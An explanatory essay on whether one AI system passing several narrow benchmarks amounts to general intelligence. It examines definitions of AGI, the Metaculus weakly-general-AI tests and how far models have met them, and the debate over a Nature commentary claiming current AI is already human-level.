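# Would one AI system that passes several narrow tests count as general intelligence?

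## What general AI, narrow AI and benchmark mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with broad, flexible competence comparable to a person's. It is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which handles one task or a small family of tasks, like the face recognition that unlocks a phone. More specific definitions of AGI vary. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it in its charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes this definition along with several competing ones. Other definitions list a few separate tests that one system must pass, such as the four used by the forecasting site Metaculus. Anyone can check whether a system passes the tests on such a list, but it is much less clear whether a system that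 passed them all would have general intelligence.

Nobody would call a program general if it only plays chess or only translates French into English. Another program might do both, along with ten other jobs, including summarising reports and writing computer code. If that program is general, it is hard to say which added task made it so.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reproduces two cut-offs for "general purpose" AI that Moës proposed in 2022. Under the simpler one, a system qualifies if one can reasonably foresee it carrying out a broad range of tasks (for example, more than ten) from an official European Union (EU) list with minimal recalibration. The twelve-task program would qualify if all its tasks were on the list, but not if it could do only ten of them. Moës conceded that this version had many loopholes and thought a benchmark would be more accurate. The system would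 have to score above a certain percentage, which Moës did not specify, on a standard EU test suite.

"General-purpose AI", a term common among policymakers, sets a lower bar than AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 experts, uses it for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specialised function, even if they don't match a person. Even this definition is hard to apply. The report includes AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, because researchers can adapt such models to several tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. But Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind, which developed AlphaFold, calls AlphaFold "very, very narrow" in the company's podcast episode *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025).

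One reason generality is hard to define is that tasks have no natural unit. *A Case for Specialisation in Non-Human Entities* (2025) compares several ways of counting them. A system looks very general if its purpose is described loosely, but so does symmetric encryption, a basic and widely used routine for scrambling messages. With a precise description such as "next-token prediction" (guessing the next piece of a text), even a chatbot looks like a specialist. Weighting each use by the money it earns gives an even odder result, because it makes the investment firm BlackRock's trading algorithm more general than a language model. The paper settles on counting the tasks that outside users can ask a system to perform. That seems the most sensible choice because it ignores the system's internal workings, just as we don't think of a large company that delivers one product as offering accounting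 and hiring services, even though it does both internally. It still leaves open whether "translate French" and "translate Spanish" are two tasks or one.

How well a system does its tasks is separate from how many it can do. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, gives the pocket calculator as an example of something superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind created a grading scheme that rates ability on levels up to "Superhuman" and separately classifies systems as narrow or general. Scientific American points out that their paper did not specify how many tasks a system must do to count as general.

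### Tests, and what people infer from them

Most of the evidence in this dispute comes from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. It is like a spelling test that every school in a town gives and marks with the same key. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of problems in AI evaluation, adds that a community of researchers typically chooses the benchmark and takes its test data to represent some task or ability. This assumption can be wrong. A child who memorised the word list the night before may do well on the spelling test but spell badly for the rest of the year.

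A test battery combines several benchmarks into one verdict or score. The rule for combining them determines whether a strong result can make up for a weak one. Moës's x% would work like a decathlon, in which a fast 100 metres can make up for a poor pole vault. If one system must pass every test on a list, failing any of them means failing overall, just as a learner driver who passes the theory paper but fails on the road gets no licence.

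Three more terms describe what a battery of tests might reveal about a system. Breadth is how many different kinds of task it does well. A handyman who can wire a socket and hang a door has more breadth than an electrician. Transfer is using what was learned on one task to do better on a different one, as when a pianist takes up the organ and can already read the music. Adaptability is the ability to learn an unfamiliar task from little experience. For example, Legg expects that users will be able to teach future systems a card game they have just made up.

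Breadth and adaptability often go together in people, but one can exist without the other. Small children learn fast but can do rather little. A machine could have a thousand skills, learned from a thousand bodies of training data, and be unable to pick up the next one unaided. Kriuk (2026), in *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, says that making models ever larger yields "broader narrow intelligence" of this sort. Kriuk goes too far in counting even the choice of a prompt (the written instruction to a model) as a human retuning the machine, since by that standard an employee who needs to be told what the job is would not be adapting either. The distinction between breadth and adaptability is still sound, and a set of familiar tasks measures breadth far more directly than adaptability.

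### The model and the system around it

A model is a mathematical representation of patterns in data, which developers produce by training it on examples. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An AI system is a working product that developers build from one or more models and other components. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines several models of different sizes with a chat interface, web access and connections to other applications. A system may also contain filters that block harmful inputs or outputs.

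A harness is the software around a model that feeds it inputs, stores its memory and carries out its actions. (The safety report uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing, and lists planning ahead and pursuing goals among the abilities it makes possible.) A good harness can raise a test score without any change to the model. It can also pass work to other software. Musser notes that today's language models can call on other computational modules to make up for their weaknesses. If a chatbot sends every chess position to a dedicated chess program and reports the reply, the product plays excellent chess, but the language model inside it may do none of the playing. Anyone who asks for "one system" to pass several tests therefore has to specify whether that means the model or the whole product.

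### Where the term came from

The first AI researchers wanted to build thinking machines and saw no need for the word "general". According to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007), an online introduction that is still updated, mainstream research moved away from that goal in the 1970s and 1980s. The original problem had turned out to be very hard, and special-purpose solutions to particular problems were within reach. Some of these were spectacular, such as Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Many people had considered chess a mark of intelligence, but Deep Blue could do nothing except play it.

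In the same year Mark Gubrud, at the University of Maryland, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about how new technologies might set off an arms race. Gubrud meant systems at least as complex and fast as the human brain that could acquire general knowledge, reason with it, and take a human's place in almost any part of industrial or military work, from managing a mine to planning a battle. Such systems need not resemble the brain or be conscious. Gubrud cared about whether they could replace people, which is understandable in a paper about armies that no longer need soldiers.

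Few AI researchers noticed the first use of the term "artificial general intelligence". It came into use after it was independently coined again around 2002, when Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on ambitious approaches to AI. The book's working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too provocative because "narrow AI is also real AI in its own sense", as he told Muehlhauser (2013) in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. He asked friends for alternatives, and Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested putting the word "general" in the name. Goertzel's *Who coined the term "AGI"?* gives two drawbacks of the existing term "strong AI". It needlessly insulted other AI by implying it was weak, even though Deep Blue was rather strong at chess, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General" also recalled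 psychology's general factor, or g, the single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. Goertzel still had reservations about the word, because no real intelligence is totally general.

*Essentials of general intelligence*, a chapter for that book which Peter Voss published online in August 2002, gives a good idea of what the group wanted. Voss (2002) argues that Deep Blue would not have become chess champion if its designers had also meant it to learn language, direct air traffic and diagnose patients. He considered the ability to acquire skills, rather than the possession of many skills, the mark of general intelligence. So one of the earliest texts to use the term already rejected simply counting tasks. A workshop with around 40 researchers followed in 2006, and a yearly conference began in 2008. Goertzel wanted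 the conferences open to every approach, and the participants never agreed on a definition.

Joanna Bryson, who was doing AI research at the time, told Scientific American that the new name worked as a pejorative, dividing researchers into those with a worthy goal and those supposedly wasting their effort on games. She has a point, since work on games later contributed a lot to AI.

### Three questions in one

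Legg says that he proposed "AGI" as the name of a field of study. People online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, using the term for a category of machines. A category needs a rule for what belongs in it, which a field of study can do without. Arguments about AGI have since tended to mix up whether a system meets a stated definition, whether that definition captures general intelligence, and whether people will call the system AGI.

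Testing can settle whether a system meets a definition if the definition is specific enough. For example, we can settle whether the twelve-task program qualifies under Moës's list by counting the items it meets. People may still disagree about which version of a test to use or who should mark it, but those are ordinary disagreements.

Judging whether the definition is a good one takes an argument about what "general" ought to mean, which no test result can supply. Wang finds four readings of the word. Critics sometimes attack one of them, a machine that can solve all problems, but no AGI researcher has proposed it. The three more serious readings are a machine that can solve every problem humans can solve, one that can solve every problem a computer could in principle solve, and one that can at least try any problem it can represent. A set of exams written for people makes sense on the human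 reading but has little to do with the other two. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, would reject the whole exercise because she thinks general intelligence does not exist, even in humans. In her view, different problems call for different abilities, some of which are in tension with each other.

Legg separates his definition of "minimal AGI" from his test for it. He defines it as an artificial agent that can do at least every kind of mental task expected of an ordinary person. To test a system, he would first give it a large set of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and failing any of them would disqualify it. If it passed them all, a team would then have a month or two to look inside the system and search for an ordinary mental task that it still could not do. Legg includes this search because a system might master any fixed set of tasks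 and still fail at things that almost anybody can do.

Whether people call a machine AGI is a question about language. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI might have arrived, or be about to arrive, with the release of its model Astra. Musser observes that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others AI systems still lack essential faculties. These verdicts do not contradict one another because they rely on different definitions. Legg guesses that within some years AI will be so capable in so many ways that people will call it AGI and argue less about whether it qualifies. He may be right, and people could call a system AGI even if it fails his own test.

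Wang concludes from the lack of consensus that claims to have achieved AGI are only personal opinions. That is fair when a claim doesn't define AGI, but one that does can be checked like any other. The definition sometimes matters a great deal. Governments have begun to mention AGI in strategies and policies, and Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, warned in Scientific American that a different definition could change how those policies apply.

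Four views of what generality requires have serious defenders. One is that a system is general if it passes enough tests of enough different kinds. Another, close to what Voss wrote in 2002, is that generality is the ability to learn new tasks efficiently. Advocates of embodiment hold that general intelligence needs a real or simulated body through which a system senses and acts. Some philosophers and scientists hold that generality depends on how a system produces its answers as well as on whether they are right.

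## A four-test definition of general AI and how far it has been met

Metaculus is a website where anyone can forecast whether or when something will happen, and the site combines the forecasts into one community prediction. In January 2020 Anthony Aguirre, the physicist who co-founded it, posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* Experts surveyed at the time disagreed widely about when general AI would arrive. In one survey, half the researchers gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, while a fifth did not give it a 50% chance until 2100. Aguirre hoped a forecasting community could narrow the range, which required a definition that outsiders could check.

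He chose four tests that a single system must pass. Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces an early wording, under which the system must:

- reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, which asks what a pronoun refers to;
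- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college admissions exam, working only from images of the pages;
- learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 of its rooms, in the equivalent of under 100 hours of play.

The question describes all four tests as easy for a typical college-educated person. That overstates how easy they are, since most people who take the SAT score below the 75th percentile. But none of the four requires genius, which is why Aguirre called the result "weakly" general.

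### The rules around the tests

The system must be "unified". It should be able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, for example, or name the objects on the screen while it plays the game. The stated aim is to exclude a product cobbled together from four specialist programs, not to add a test of introspection.

Two kinds of evidence can settle the question: a direct demonstration, or a "confident credible statement" by the developers that their system could pass. A company could therefore in principle settle it with a press release and no demonstration. If people dispute a claim, a panel made up of the question's author and two AI experts he picks in good faith decides by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system and its abilities, even if the panel rules much later, so the correct answer could be a date that has already passed.

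The wording of the Metaculus question has changed in two ways that matter. The first version defined "an artificial general intelligence" by these tests, and the question's web address still contains that phrase, but the current title refers only to a "weakly general AI system". The first version also allowed fewer than ten SAT exams in the system's training data, though the system could train on other mathematics problems. The 2026 text has no such limit. Dropping it was practical, because developers rarely disclose their training data, and data covering much of the web probably includes more than ten SAT exams. It also made the test easier, because the limit was meant to distinguish a system that can do the mathematics from one that has already trained on the questions.

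By early 2026 many people thought the list was nearly complete. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, said that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had passed the Turing test, its GPT-3 the Winograd test and its GPT-4 the SAT, which left only the Atari game. This tally is partly right. Mollick took it from a post by Stefan Schubert, and Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports it.

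### Conversation

In a Turing test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and then says which is the person. The test has no set questions, so a judge might ask what the other party had for lunch and whether it was worth the money, then follow up on the answer. This made the test look hard in 2020, because a program could not prepare for every line of questioning and a single odd reply could give it away.

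The Loebner silver medal was for a program that could pass a text-only Turing test, and no program ever won it. The contest stopped after 2019, so a system can now meet the criterion only through a test judged to be "of the type". Metaculus has had trouble resolving similar questions before. It resolved a 2021 question on when the Loebner Prize would award a silver medal as "ambiguous". Another, *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?*, closed with a community prediction of 60% and was still unresolved in December 2024.

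The best evidence that an AI system has passed the Turing test comes from *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego. They recruited two groups, undergraduates at their university and paid participants from an online platform. Each judge spent five minutes in two simultaneous text conversations, one with another participant and one with an AI system, and then chose which was the human. A machine that judges could not tell from a person would be chosen half the time.

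In Jones and Bergen's test, judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* cites this result in arguing that current AI has reached human level. The figure depends heavily on Jones and Bergen's instruction to play a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When the model was given only a minimal instruction to pass as human, judges picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a very simple 1960s chatbot included for comparison, 23% of the time.

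So GPT-4.5 passed with the help of a page of instructions on how to act. This seems fair, since the test has always been about imitation and human spies get briefings too. The short conversations are a bigger weakness. Each side could send only a handful of messages in five minutes, whereas judges in some of the later Loebner contests had around 25 minutes. GPT-4.5's judges were also ordinary people with no special skill at exposing machines. A simple way to expose one would be to ask how to make a chemical weapon. A person would probably make a joke or tell the judge to go away, whereas a commercial chatbot tends to give a short lecture about safety.

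On a plain reading of the criterion, GPT-4.5 passed. A strict panel could still ask for longer conversations with more suspicious judges.

### Pronouns

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that people resolve without noticing. In the best-known example, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and the reader has to say what "it" is. If "big" becomes "small", the answer changes from the trophy to the suitcase. Guessing between the two nouns gets half the answers right. Grammar doesn't help because "it" could refer to either noun, and knowing which words tend to appear together doesn't help much because the two versions are almost identical. Hector Levesque, the computer scientist who proposed the challenge, reasoned that a machine would need everyday knowledge about objects and containers.

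Metaculus had good reason to ask for a "robust" version, because Levesque's original challenge had fewer than 300 items and a language model had already scored 90.1% on them in 2019, before Aguirre posted the question. The researchers who reported that score also built WinoGrande, a much larger test of about 44,000 items, and filtered out sentences that a program could solve through accidental word associations. People score about 94% on it. The Metaculus question gives WinoGrande as an example of a robust version.

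GPT-3 did not reach 90% on either test. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model, reports scores between 88% and 90% on the original schemas, depending on how many worked examples the prompt contained. On WinoGrande, the test that Metaculus names, GPT-3 scored 70.2% with no examples and 77.7% with several, so its best score was more than twelve points short. GPT-4 came closer in 2023 but still fell short, with 87.5%. The popular claim probably comes from GPT-3's scores on the original schemas, an older and easier test on which it just missed the threshold.

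| System | Year | WinoGrande score | Trained on the test's own examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 77.7% | No |
| UNICORN | 2021 | 91.3% | Yes |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 87.5% | No |

The first model to score above 90% appears to have been UNICORN, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Its developers took an existing language model and trained it further, first on several sets of multiple-choice questions about common sense and then on WinoGrande's own practice items, which the criterion allows. UNICORN could not hold a conversation or play a game, but it met this criterion about two years before GPT-4, a far more versatile system, fell short of it. Researchers have since come to doubt that the schemas measure common sense.

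### School mathematics

A typical SAT item gives the equation 3x + 5 = 20 and asks for the value of 6x + 10. A student can solve for x, or notice that 6x + 10 is twice 3x + 5 and answer 40 straight away. Other items show a graph or a triangle and ask about a slope or an angle. In 2020 the mathematics was a serious obstacle, because GPT-3 made mistakes multiplying two-digit numbers. Reading the test was another, because the system gets only pictures of the pages and has to work out which diagram goes with which question.

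GPT-4 comfortably met the SAT mathematics criterion, which requires beating three-quarters of students. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives it a score of 700 out of 800, around the 89th percentile. Its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 590, around the 70th percentile. Blockchain.News describes the achievement as roughly 75% accuracy, which confuses the percentage of students beaten with the percentage of questions answered correctly.

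OpenAI tested GPT-4 under looser conditions than the criterion set. It gave the model the questions as text, added an image only where a question needed one, and included worked answers from a similar exam in the prompt. A version of GPT-4 that could not see images scored 690, so the run did little to test whether the model could read pages. OpenAI also did not disclose enough about the training data for anyone to apply the old limit of ten exams. The result is good evidence that GPT-4 could do the mathematics, but weak evidence that it met the criterion as written. Later models routinely read photographed pages, so few people doubt that one of them could pass a properly run test.

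### The Atari game

In *Montezuma's Revenge* the player guides an explorer through the rooms of an underground temple. In the first room, which is typical, the explorer starts on a platform near the top, climbs down a ladder, jumps to a rope and then to a ledge, climbs down again, leaps over a rolling skull and climbs up to a key. Most mistakes along the way are fatal. The player scores no points until the explorer reaches the key, which opens a door to more rooms.

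Game-playing programs learned mainly by trial and error. They pressed buttons roughly at random and repeated whatever raised the score. This works in a game like *Breakout*, where even clumsy play hits a few bricks. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, random play almost never reaches the key, so the program gets almost no points to learn from. DeepMind's Atari program, published in *Nature* in 2015, beat a professional human tester at many games but scored zero at this one. People do better immediately because they already know that ladders are for climbing and skulls are dangerous.

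Researchers later solved much of this problem by rewarding curiosity. In 2018 OpenAI built an agent that earned a bonus for reaching unfamiliar screens, and it sometimes finished the game's first level. It had trained on around two billion video frames, or about 9,000 hours of play. Uber's Go-Explore soon scored far higher by saving promising positions and reloading them, which the original console did not allow. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set, again after an enormous amount of practice. An earlier Metaculus question about the game, which Aguirre opened in 2017, had reached an estimate of June 2019. Progress on the game was quick, but the 100-hour limit kept the criterion difficult because it requires learning at closer to a human pace.

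General-purpose models had the opposite strengths and weaknesses in the game. They can draw on knowledge of what a ladder is, but early versions were poor at seeing and steering. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games*, a hobbyist's account of trying games on OpenAI's computer-using agent Operator, found that it struggled with spatial relationships and contrasting colours. The essay considers the Metaculus question resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 both appeared, with only the requirement that one unified system learn the game in under 100 hours keeping it open. This understates the importance of that requirement, because GPT-3 could not play Atari and Agent57 could not read a sentence, so it is hard to see how the two amounted to one general system.

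A more recent model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, has finished the whole of a different game, the puzzle game *Portal*, but not in real time. A player known as CozyBlaze ran it with a modified tool that froze the game whenever the model was choosing a move. Notebookcheck reports that the run involved about 24 hours of raw footage and 3,300 separate calls to the game's controls. A large model may need many seconds to choose a move that a child makes in a fraction of a second, so without the pauses its character would often die before it could act.

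A system playing *Montezuma's Revenge* could pause the game in the same way. Whether that would break the Metaculus rule depends on the purpose of the 100-hour limit. The rule specifies "the equivalent of" less than 100 hours of real-time play, which suggests counting time inside the game. If the limit is meant to restrict practice, pausing doesn't matter, because the model sees no extra frames. But pausing before every jump removes the need for quick reactions and makes the game more like chess. Aguirre's wording seems meant mainly to limit practice, so pausing alone should probably not disqualify a run.

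The verb "learn" is also hard to apply to a large language model, which has very likely read some of the maps and walkthroughs of *Montezuma's Revenge* that have been online for decades. The hundred hours were supposed to cover everything a system knows about the game, but a model that already knows the map has had a kind of practice that they don't include. Human players also read guides, which the criterion does not cover.

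### Has any one system passed all four?

Metaculus requires a single system to pass all four tests, so passes by different systems do not meet its definition. GPT-4.5 passed the conversation test when instructed to play a part, UNICORN was the first to pass the pronoun test, and GPT-4 reached the required SAT score. None of these results covers the fourth test, the Atari game.

No developer appears to have published results for one system on all four tests, probably more from lack of incentive than lack of ability. Companies want to report a new model's results on difficult current benchmarks, and WinoGrande and school mathematics stopped being impressive some time ago. Testing a model on an old console game takes time and money and doesn't help sell it. A convincing Turing test is awkward for a company because its product has to deny being an AI.

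A recent model would very likely pass the two written tests, and with suitable instructions it ought to do at least as well as GPT-4.5 in conversation. But that is an inference from results on separate occasions, and requiring one system is meant to make such inferences unnecessary. The same model, with the same harness and settings, should take all four tests. If engineers rewrite the harness for each test, people will disagree about whether one system took them all.

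### The forecasts

The Decoder, a German AI news site, reported at one point that forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026, about 25 years earlier than they had expected in early 2020. The predicted date then began to move later. The figures below are medians, meaning that forecasters as a group think the event is equally likely to come before or after each date.

| When recorded | Weakly general AI | Stricter question | Source |
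|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | | Metaculus |
| September 2025 | April 2027 | | Metaculus |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Metaculus |
| March 2026 | April 2028 | September 2032 | Metaculus; Longterm Wiki for the stricter question |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | | Metaculus |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

Both questions were still open at the July reading. Forecasters gave the weaker one a 25% chance of resolving to a date before late September 2026 and a 25% chance of resolving to November 2029 or later.

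Mollick found it odd that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT came out, even though AI had improved so much. The forecast moved later partly because it has to when a predicted date passes without the event. Another reason is that forecasters are predicting when someone will demonstrate or credibly announce a system that meets particular conditions. A forecaster could believe that a capable system already exists and still give a late date because they expect nobody to bother testing it on an Atari game. So a later median does not necessarily mean that forecasters have become more pessimistic about AI.

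### The stricter question

Metaculus's companion question, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, omits the word "weakly". It has the same clause about a unified system, but its tests are ones that "at least some humans" can complete, rather than ones a typical graduate can.

The Turing test lasts two hours, and participants can send images and audio as well as text. The judges are told to ask difficult questions and try to identify the machine. These conditions address most complaints about five-minute versions of the test. The system must also have the robotic skill to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

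The other two tests are written. One is MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues that covers 57 subjects, from abstract algebra to world religions. The system must average 90% overall and score at least 75% in every subject. The other is APPS, a set of programming problems. The system must solve 90% of the problems at job-interview level on its first attempt.

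Requiring 75% in every subject is a good idea because a high average can conceal a serious gap. But the requirement depends on the answer key being right. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues checked a sample of the questions by hand and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. Some questions were unclear, and others had a wrong answer marked as correct. A system could therefore fail virology despite understanding it, or pass by memorising the faulty key.

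The stricter question is still much harder overall, mainly because of the car and the long conversation, but some people consider even that one too easy. The play-money betting site Manifold has a market called *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* It resolves to yes if its creator thinks it would be absurd to call the winning system AGI. The creator's rough guide is whether anything fundamental would stop the system from, say, running a company or developing medicines. The market stood at 76% in favour of "too weak", but very few people had traded in it, so the number is of little use as a forecast.

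### What forecasters dislike about the criteria

Many of the complaints come from people who use forecasting sites. One is that all the tasks on the list are short, so a system could pass every one and still be unable to hold down a job. An SAT section takes about an hour and working out what a pronoun refers to takes a second, whereas an office worker may spend weeks on a project that keeps changing.

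The definition could also exclude a system that can do almost any desk work, either because its safety training makes it bad at passing as human or because nobody has tested it on the temple-exploration task.

Another complaint is that it isn't clear how many forecasters have read the question's full conditions and how many are giving a date for their own idea of AGI. Defenders reply that regular Metaculus users are used to checking how a question's conditions differ from its title. That may well be true, but newspapers and policymakers mostly see the title and the date.

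The most serious objection is to the word "unified", because a developer could meet that requirement by training one existing language model further on exactly these four tasks. The result would be a single network with no separate Atari part, and it could chat about its progress while it played, but there would be no reason to expect it to be good at a fifth task. The early limit on SAT papers gave one of the four tests some protection against this kind of preparation, but it no longer applies.

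Supporters of the question answer that nobody has built such a system, although it is probably feasible. They expect a general-purpose model to pass first, and they think it could not pass four such different tests unless it could also do many other things.

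## The case that passing enough varied tests is sufficient

People who think tests could establish general intelligence argue that we have never had much other evidence of anyone's intelligence. Teachers and employers find out what people can do by giving them tasks. On this view, a machine that does enough different tasks well enough has general intelligence in the same sense as a capable person, and the strongest objection to Metaculus's four tests is that there are too few of them.

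### Turing's reason for testing behaviour

Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, made the classic case in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question of whether machines can think, which he called "too meaningless to deserve discussion", with the conversation test now called the Turing test. Answering the original question would require definitions of "machine" and "think", and he argued that taking those from ordinary usage would amount to settling the matter with an opinion poll.

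A Turing test is already a set of varied tests. In Turing's sample exchange, the judge asks for a sonnet about a Scottish bridge, the sum of two five-digit numbers and a move in a chess endgame. The conversation is typed, which hides the machine's appearance and voice because Turing considered them irrelevant.

Some of Turing's contemporaries objected that a machine might write a sonnet without having any thoughts or feelings. He replied that the same doubt applies to other people. We can't be certain that someone else thinks without being that person, so we follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Anyone who assumes that people think because of how they talk needs a reason not to assume the same of a machine that talks equally well. Turing also accepted that a machine might fail his test because it thinks in a very unhuman way, so he treated a pass as good evidence of thinking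 and a failure as weak evidence against it.

Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine after five minutes of questioning. When GPT-4.5 played an introverted young person in Jones and Bergen's experiment, judges were right only 27% of the time. That is far below Turing's 70% limit, though it came a couple of decades later than he predicted.

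### The argument of February 2026

The most prominent recent version of the argument is *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature* by the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on philosophy and data science. They answer yes. They start from a common informal definition, under which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They don't think there is an exact threshold, but they think people clearly qualify and pocket calculators clearly don't.

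Their argument has three premises:

1. Individual people have general intelligence.
2. We recognise it in other people from their behaviour, conversation and problem-solving, without looking inside their heads.
3. The same kind of evidence should count when it comes from a machine.

No single test is decisive, but evidence from different tests accumulates, and Chen and colleagues think there is already more than enough to count current language models as general intelligence.

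They also argue that general intelligence does not require four things critics often ask for. It does not require perfection, since experts make mistakes in their own fields, or every skill, since no individual has them all. A machine need not resemble a human, because the brain is only one way to build a mind. Nor must it be superintelligent, because then no person would qualify. Erika Johnson, who wrote about the commentary for the University of California, gives their example of an octopus, which can control eight arms independently, though nobody considers people less intelligent because they can't.

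All four points depend on whether an ordinary person would meet the proposed standard. This is the most convincing part of the commentary. A critic who disqualifies a chatbot for confidently stating something false would also have to disqualify any witness who has misremembered a face. Some philosophers replied, in the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, that these are different kinds of mistakes. A professor can usually say roughly where their knowledge runs out, whereas a language model's errors are harder to predict. That is a good reason to check a model's work, but it bears more on the model's reliability than on how many kinds of task it can do.

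Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The "Turing-test level" consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert level consists of gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman level requires revolutionary scientific discoveries.

They consider the first two levels met. They can point to GPT-4.5's result for conversation and, for the expert level, to language models reaching gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and to models' performance on doctoral-level problems. They don't require the third level because hardly any people reach it. We credit individual people, such as new colleagues, with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than an olympiad result.

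The third level has also come closer since they wrote. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) adds that GPT-6 Astra, a less capable model, formalised and verified the proof.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks language models were general well before this. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that the models of the time already qualified because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. He told Musser that predicting the next word is a special task because doing it well requires knowing a great deal about the world. Once a system has language, people can ask it to do an open-ended set of things.

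This helps explain why one kind of system passes such different tests, which a list of passes cannot do by itself. The explanation doesn't work for people, since brain damage can take away someone's speech and leave their chess and mathematics intact, but Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in a language model. He may be right, but being able to ask a model for anything doesn't guarantee a good answer, and the early models attempted far more than they could do.

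### Where the inference is open to attack

Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on Daily Nous, thinks the important step in Chen and colleagues' argument is the assumption that humans have general intelligence. They acknowledge Gopnik's view that nobody has it, but set it aside as too remote from most discussion of AI. Easwaran doubts that Turing would have shared their assumption. Turing had an exact idea of a universal computer, one that can run any program any other computer can, but it isn't clear that he thought intelligence was universal in this way. His paper barely uses the word "intelligence" after the title.

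A defender of testing could simply give up the word. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that researchers should stop asking whether a model is intelligent and measure only its generality, which they define as its expected performance over a range of tasks:

E(M) = average of f(M, t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(M, t) is model M's score on task t, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how likely each task is to come up. The formula includes no hidden trait behind the scores. Someone who accepts it can therefore deny that passing many tests is merely a sign of generality, because on this definition generality is nothing more than performing well on many tasks. This avoids Gopnik's objection, but whether a model counts as general then depends on the choice of Q. The same model could rate as very general if Q covers the tasks of an accounting office and very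 poorly if Q covers those of a nursery.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin disputes the premise that the same evidence should count equally for machines as for people. In a grocery shop, he argues, a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but it would be foolish to rely on one if you knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing fake apples. Similarly, good conversation is strong evidence of intelligence in a person, because we already know that the person has a human brain and isn't reading the answers off a phone. It is weaker evidence in a system that engineers built to produce humanlike text. Maudlin concludes that treating the two cases differently is sound reasoning from all the available information, not bias.

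Maudlin is right that the same performance can prove less when it comes from a machine. But this could equally be a reason to demand more and harder tests, and Chen and colleagues already cite performances well beyond anything we ask of a person. No number of tests would satisfy Maudlin, because he thinks intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its output.

Vannacci (2026) argues in a *Nature* reply, *AI and the human mind*, that scientists have to explain human behaviour by intelligence because they don't fully understand how the mind works. Engineers, according to Vannacci, do know how language models work, since they built them to predict pieces of text, and that is enough to explain what the models do. But if knowing how something works ruled out its being intelligent, people would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists fully explained the brain. Engineers also understand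 how language models work only in outline. Bergen told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building such capable systems.

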